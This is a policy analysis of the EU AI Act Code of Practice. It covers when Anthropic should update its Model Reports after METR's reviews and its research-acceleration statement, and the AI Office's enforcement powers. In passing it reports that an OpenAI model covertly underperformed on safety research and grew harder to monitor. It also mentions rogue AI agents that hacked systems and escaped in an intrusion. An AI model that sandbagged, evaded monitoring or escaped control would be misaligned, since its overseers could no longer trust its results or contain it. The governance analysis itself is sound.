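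In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

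Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 was below its threshold of 2, but the uncertainty in any such estimate is many times larger than the 0.03 difference. A reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was some way off when, by the company's own figures, it was within the margin of error.

Critics have questioned whether METR is independent enough to judge Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to social ties between the two organisations' staff and argues that METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors. If those ties bias METR, they presumably make it more lenient, so they give readers more reason to doubt its reassurance that the risk is low than to doubt its criticisms.

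### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

Anthropic disclosed its position on the threshold in filings for investors while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both filings and notes that Anthropic expressly did not base the decision on what it had observed from current models.

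The policy allows this. In Cotra's summary (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026), the company crosses the threshold when it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

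A day before the second filing, Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The same distinction determines which of the Code's documents the threshold statement affects.

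### When the conclusion survives but the reason doesn't

Under the Code, a company must update its Model Report if its risk justification no longer holds. A reviewer who agrees that the risk is acceptable can therefore still give the company grounds for an update by showing that its reasons don't support that conclusion.

The following example uses invented numbers to show why the reasons matter. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if the model is capable of causing one, it is severely misaligned, and the safeguards fail to stop it. The risk is the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it.

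| | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's view of the current model | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer's view of the current model | 0.4% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Company's view of a stronger model | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Reviewer's view of a stronger model | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The company and the reviewer agree exactly on how dangerous the current model is, but for a much more capable model, the reviewer's estimate of the danger is 25 times the company's.

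The disagreement affects the current model too, because the Code requires a safety margin for abilities that tests missed. If the reviewer's 0.4% figure were actually 4%, the total risk on the reviewer's view would rise tenfold, to 1%. The company needs a wide margin for capability when limited capability is nearly the only thing keeping the risk down.

Whether METR's October review undermined Anthropic's justification depends on what Anthropic argued in its Model Report. If it argued only that Mythos 5 was too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever its goals, METR's criticism of the alignment evidence would not affect that argument. If the argument also relied on good alignment or effective monitoring, METR had given Anthropic reason to believe that part of it had failed. The public risk report seems closer to the second case, since most of its eight claims concern misalignment and safeguards.

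METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk is a separate ground because it concerns the validity of the evaluations. It would apply even if every result in the report were accurate. Developers sometimes discover a propensity late. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on some safety research.

### Faster progress and the Model Report

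The November finding is mainly about Anthropic's research as a whole. Mythos 5 had the same abilities in November as in July, and a company's faster progress towards its next model doesn't by itself make the last one more dangerous.

There is one important exception. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk and includes self-improvement in its description of loss of control. If Anthropic had argued in the Model Report that Mythos 5 was safe partly because it didn't double the speed of research, METR's finding that the July models may already have done so would be directly relevant to that justification. The original assessment might then have been materially inaccurate, which the Code gives as an example of a reason to update.

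Measure 7.5 also seems relevant. It requires signatories to give the AI Office enough information in the Model Report to understand whether developing, releasing or using the model materially changes the systemic risk landscape. Its examples include scaling laws that point to new ways of improving models, more efficient architectures, and anything that makes protections less effective, such as written reasoning that humans find harder to read. A model that does a substantial share of the research on its successors fits the general description well, although it isn't one of the examples.

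Measure 7.5 governs what goes into a Model Report but doesn't create a separate duty to update one. Anthropic could therefore leave the acceleration out of an unchanged model's report until something else required an update, but would have to include it in the next new report if it thought the model had contributed materially.

The AI Office would also be entitled to more than the public got. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it could help competitors, but that isn't a permitted reason for redacting a Model Report. If the AI Office needed that evidence to understand how a model had changed the risk landscape, Anthropic had to share enough of it for that purpose, under the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

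### Faster progress and the Framework

The case for revising the Framework is stronger because the Framework forecasts when the company's models will reach the next risk tier. A forecast that assumed the old pace of progress would be badly wrong after November.

Suppose that on 10 November 2026 a company's Framework forecast that the company would reach a new tier for loss of control in January 2028, 14 months away at the old pace. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 times that pace, it would take nearly 11 months, until early October 2027. At twice the pace it would take 7 months, until June 2027, and at three times the pace less than 5 months, until the end of March 2027. Even the smallest speed-up brings the date forward by about three months, so the company should correct the forecast and give the AI Office the new version.

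The wording of the two tests supports the same conclusion. A Framework needs an early assessment if something has undermined its adequacy *or will do so*, while the general test for a Model Report is whether something has already undermined the justification. Anthropic based its threshold statement on what it expected from future models, which closely matches the "will do so" part of the Framework test.

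杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that Anthropic was considering updating its policy to preserve human control over the design of future models. If its Framework under the Code also covers this, Anthropic would need to update the Framework to match.

It isn't certain that it does. Anthropic's Framework is probably its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the RSP. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms in which Nathan Calvin objected that this document has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Most of the effect METR measured comes from Anthropic's internal use of its models. The Code requires signatories to account for models they use themselves, so if Calvin is right and this document is the Framework, its adequacy was already doubtful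 before November.

### Did Anthropic owe the AI Office an updated Model Report?

The best argument for an update combines METR's two findings. METR concluded in October that the risk was low mainly because capabilities were limited, and in November that capabilities were growing twice as fast as before. The main reason for the low risk was therefore likely to disappear sooner than Anthropic's past record suggested. If the AI Office was relying on a Model Report that attributed the low risk largely to alignment training and monitoring, it would focus on the wrong factors and might accept a more capable model with the same safeguards, believing that those safeguards had kept the risk low.

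The best argument against requiring a full risk assessment is that the October review contained no new facts. METR read Anthropic's internal report and weighed the evidence differently. Anthropic already knew about the examples it had withheld from the public, and may have described them in full to the AI Office. The model was the same, and METR agreed that its risk was low. If a difference of opinion were enough to require a full assessment, companies would have a reason not to invite serious critics. The threshold statement was about future models, which will need their own reports.

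The worry about discouraging critics is serious, but an update of this kind needn't take much work, because the company can reuse its test results and rewrite the argument that connects them to the conclusion. Anthropic has revised a risk argument quickly before. METR reviewed a version of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 dated 11 February and received a revised one on 3 March, 20 days later (METR, 2026).

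Under the Code, the test is whether a signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has failed, and a detailed critique by a competent evaluator can supply those grounds even if it contains no new facts. Anthropic therefore probably had to update its Model Report if the report treated alignment or monitoring as essential, but probably didn't if it relied only on the model's limited capabilities. The November assessment strengthens the case for an update but would probably not be enough on its own, unless the Model Report made a claim about how much the model speeds up research.

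The release of Mythos 5.2 was an early opportunity for Anthropic to address both findings. Its system card came out 20 days after METR's October review and four days after the November publications. Anthropic had to justify the release to the AI Office in a new Model Report, or in an updated one if the change from an earlier version was material. It could not reasonably have repeated its July argument there without answering METR.

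Anthropic could avoid this uncertainty next time by using the list of conditions that every Model Report must contain. If it accepts a model's risk mainly because the model's capabilities are limited, it could list a doubling in the pace of its research as a condition for reconsidering that decision. A statement to investors like the one of 10 November would then be a ground for updating the Model Report, without any need to argue about whether it was material.

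## The AI Office's first information requests and what enforcement can reach

A signatory that updates a Model Report late, in too little detail or not at all breaks a voluntary commitment, but the Commission can't fine it for that alone. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the AI Act or for mishandling a formal request for information, and it has had legal powers to investigate both since 2 August 2026.

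### Breaking the Code and breaking the Act

Article 101 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act. The Commission can also fine a provider that fails to answer a formal request for information, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, doesn't carry out a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access to a model for an evaluation. Article 101 doesn't list breaches of the Code as grounds for a fine. The Code's deadlines matter legally because meeting them is one way to satisfy Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but sets no timetable for documentation.

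| What the company does | Under the Code | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Approves an update in good time but sends it two weeks late | Breach of Measure 7.7 | Probably no breach, because Article 55 has no such deadline |
| Sends an update with conclusions but little evidence | Breach of Commitment 7 | A breach if the assessment behind it was also inadequate |
| Learns that its risk justification has failed and doesn't reassess the risk | Breach of Measure 7.6 | Probably a breach of the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk |
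| Doesn't report a serious incident | Breach of Commitment 9 | Breach of the duty to report serious incidents |

Even the company in the first row could lose the Commission's trust. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other providers should expect to receive more requests for information and to answer them in more detail. If a signatory kept missing the Code's deadlines, the AI Office would have good reason to treat it like a company that never signed.

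The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

When the Commission sets a fine, it has to take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. Article 101 doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. Suppose two companies ignore a serious jailbreak for four months, and only one has signed the Code. The signatory could argue for a smaller fine because it accepted closer supervision and kept most of its promises. But it also agreed in writing to update its report within a reasonable time, so it would have a harder time denying negligence.

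### What the Commission can do

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a provider has written to comply with Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check compliance. For a signatory, this covers the Framework, the Model Reports and their supporting records. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

Article 92 lets the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, evaluate a model itself to assess compliance when the information it has received isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging, so that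 the company can't see what the evaluators are testing.

An evaluation could show that a Model Report is out of date even without proof of what the company knew. If the report gives a score of 32% on a hacking test and the Office's evaluators get 47% from the same version of the model, the company has to explain the difference.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. Oddly, that provision doesn't mention Article 55, so the Commission can't simply use it to make a company redo an outdated risk assessment. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

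The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 sets only its general condition for this, that the request be necessary and appropriate. Under the text, the Commission can therefore ask for a model's withdrawal more directly than for a new assessment, although it would struggle to justify a withdrawal over a late document.

The gap may not matter much in practice. If the Office requests the current Model Report and gets one that doesn't address a well-known jailbreak, it has evidence against the company. If the company hurriedly updates the report first, the Office gets the update it wanted.

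A provider can also settle with the Commission by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, which the Commission can then make binding. For example, a provider might agree to tighten a filter and to reassess the model within 30 days of any successful attack on it, which would set a specific deadline in place of the Code's "reasonable amount of time". A commitment that concerned only paperwork would probably not qualify, because commitments have to address the risk itself.

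### From a missed update to a fine

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages excluding annexes. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and every formal request about the matter restarts the five years. Suppose a company finishes an update in March 2027 that was due in October 2026. The Commission has until March 2032 to fine it. If the Commission requests information about the delay in June 2030, the deadline moves to June 2035. Further requests could extend the deadline to March 2037 at the latest, ten years after the breach ended, unless a court case suspends the time limit.

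In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. This requires an apparent infringement of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A missing report would not meet that test unless the model itself seemed dangerous.

### The requests of 24 August 2026

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August, three weeks after it got them, when it sent formal requests for information to several providers of general-purpose models. Foo had reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was in talks with the two companies about their models' hacking incidents.

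The Commission appears not to have published the requests or named the recipients. Euractiv was the first to report on them, two days later, in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received safety questions and that others had not, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

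OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely recipients. Constantin reported that both received formal requests after that summer's incidents, though these may not have been the August requests.

Some coverage gave a larger number. The headline of Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) refers to dozens of companies. That figure probably includes separate requests about copyright, which Euractiv reported had gone to more than 30 firms. Boursorama also quotes the nearest thing to an official statement, a written comment by Virkkunen that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies meet their obligations.

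Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, adds that the document was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The AI Act is stricter on paper, since Article 101 also allows fines for failing to answer. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also describes refusal as finable on its own. According to Euractiv, however, a company risks a fine only after ignoring a second request.

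### What the questions have to do with updates

The four subjects Virkkunen named did not include whether companies had updated their Model Reports on time, but answers to the information requests could still reveal an outdated report.

The first subject was how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI, including the security of physical infrastructure. If a company's answer describes different protections from those in its Framework or Model Report, at least one of the accounts is wrong or out of date.

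The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Outside evaluation and monitoring are two of the main ways a company learns that its risk justification has failed, so a company that does little of either is less likely to notice that an update is due.

The question about how companies respond to outside safety recommendations may be the most useful. A good answer would show when a recommendation arrived, who considered it and what the company decided. The changelog needn't include discovery dates, so the Office could compare it with the dates in the answer to see whether an update took three weeks or five months, or never came. METR's reviews of Anthropic contain the sort of recommendations an answer should cover.

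By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the requests had led to a fine, an evaluation or a corrective measure. Euronews reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents, but the Commission may not have opened formal proceedings, because it can use its investigative powers before doing so.

Three months without a result is not surprising. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases produced a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks they still mattered because platforms that had treated compliance as a formality started to take it seriously.

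### How much the AI Office can see

The European Commission says companies submit Frameworks, Model Reports, updates and incident reports through EU SEND, its document transfer system. The AI Office should therefore be able to establish when each document arrived, but it can't tell from that when the company should have started writing it.

Measure 10.1 of the Code covers what the Office can ask for beyond these documents. Signatories must keep detailed, current descriptions of each model's architecture, evaluations and protections and, as far as they know, of how AI systems use the model. They must keep these descriptions for at least ten years after releasing the model. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing any method they rely on as best practice or state-of-the-art. They can store this information in different systems as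 long as they can assemble it when the Office asks.

Those records should include any decision that a change was immaterial, but the Code doesn't prescribe how much detail they need. A company that avoided a month of testing through such a decision might have recorded only "Reviewed, no material impact". It's also unclear whether the ten-year minimum covers key decisions as well as the technical descriptions.

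The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission that the Office's resources didn't match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

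For comparison, METR used about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study the pace of research at one company. A unit of 36 could run about 14 such studies at once if it did nothing else, but it also has to read every Model Report and incident report, hold regular discussions with providers and prepare legal cases against some of the world's richest companies. The unit could therefore investigate a few serious suspicions well, but it could hardly check every signatory's judgement about every release.

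Outside experts can help, though Christoph points out that few are qualified to assess the most advanced models. When appointing one, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against conflicts of interest, but many of the best evaluators gained their skills by working with these companies.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

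Information can also reach the Office from people who don't speak for the company. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels:

- The **Whistleblower Tool** is for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models.
- A **dedicated channel for downstream providers** is for companies that build AI systems on someone else's model and believe that its provider has broken the rules.
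- The **Complaint Tool** is open to everyone, but covers providers of AI systems that the Office supervises.

The Whistleblower Tool is probably the most useful of these for finding missing updates. An employee may know that a jailbreak report arrived in July and that a manager called it immaterial in order to protect a launch date, which nobody outside the company could discover from the model's behaviour.

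Downstream companies know less about a provider's decisions, but they notice when a model's behavior changes. If their complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear their views before closing the case. A member of the public who believes that a provider has ignored a published jailbreak has no obvious channel for reporting it, because the Complaint Tool is for AI systems and the Model Report concerns the underlying model.

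Researchers who find a serious flaw could also report it to the scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts. The panel can formally alert the Office or ask the Commission to request information from the provider.

### What the public can see

Under Measure 10.2, a signatory must publish summaries of its Framework, its Model Reports and their updates only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment's results and of the model's protections. The Code doesn't specify for whom publication has to be necessary, and the signatory initially decides whether it is.

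A reasonable test for publishing an update would be whether anyone outside the company needs the information to deal with a risk. Other signatories often do, because an incident involving a similar model can oblige them to update their own reports. After the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, every company with a comparable model needed to know how the agents had escaped and which protections had failed. An update that explained this would be a strong candidate for publication, unlike one that recorded a three-point gain on a benchmark.

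### Companies that write their own tests

More access would not solve every problem. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that providers largely wrote themselves. Companies decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, then present these choices as technical findings.

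One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task had it not refused. This is the cautious choice, because it risks overstating a model's abilities rather than understating them. A company that counted refusals as failures could report much lower scores for an identical model.

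OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, treating its good alignment as the main safeguard. Better science might show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but it couldn't show how much deterioration is acceptable.

Martino Lena proposes that the next version of the Code include a public list, owned by the regulator, of the points in a model's life where a company has to make a value judgement. Each provider would record its decision at each point and the principle behind it. Lena doesn't want the Office to make these decisions, but it could compare companies and question the outliers.

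The criticism is largely right but overstates the Office's weakness. The Code doesn't define "material", but Article 55 imposes a legal duty that the courts interpret, and a company can't reduce that duty by writing a lenient Framework. The Office can also run its own evaluations and choose how to count refusals. The proposed list would still be useful for updates. If it included decisions that a change is immaterial, it would restore something like the explanation that the third draft required and the final Code dropped.

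### Dialogue or formal requests

In an FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice". It planned to continue and perhaps intensify these discussions after August, and to use its formal powers where discussion wasn't enough. Mätzler describes supervision before August as "very cooperative".

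There are good reasons for this approach. Many of the Code's terms are unclear, and it would be unfair to fine a company for misreading a rule that the Office has never explained. Engineers talk more freely about a failed safeguard when lawyers aren't checking every sentence. In a two-hour meeting, a small unit can also settle a question that would take months in formal proceedings.

Before August, the Commission relied on providers to give it access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI offered access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the Office would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. In July, members of parliament, think tanks and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter urging the Office to use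 those powers as soon as concerns arose.

Virkkunen's explanation for not sending the safety questions to every provider also raises a problem of equal treatment. A company that gives a misleading answer to a formal request risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. The same answer in an informal discussion probably carries no such risk, because this fine seems to apply only to answers under Article 91. Statements from the companies closest to the Office could therefore have the least legal force.

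The Office could keep its discussions and also send a short formal request twice a year to every signatory with a systemic-risk model. It could ask which changes and outside findings the company had judged immaterial since its last Model Report, when the company learned of each one, and why it decided no update was necessary. Article 91 already allows this, so the Office wouldn't have to wait for a new version of the Code.
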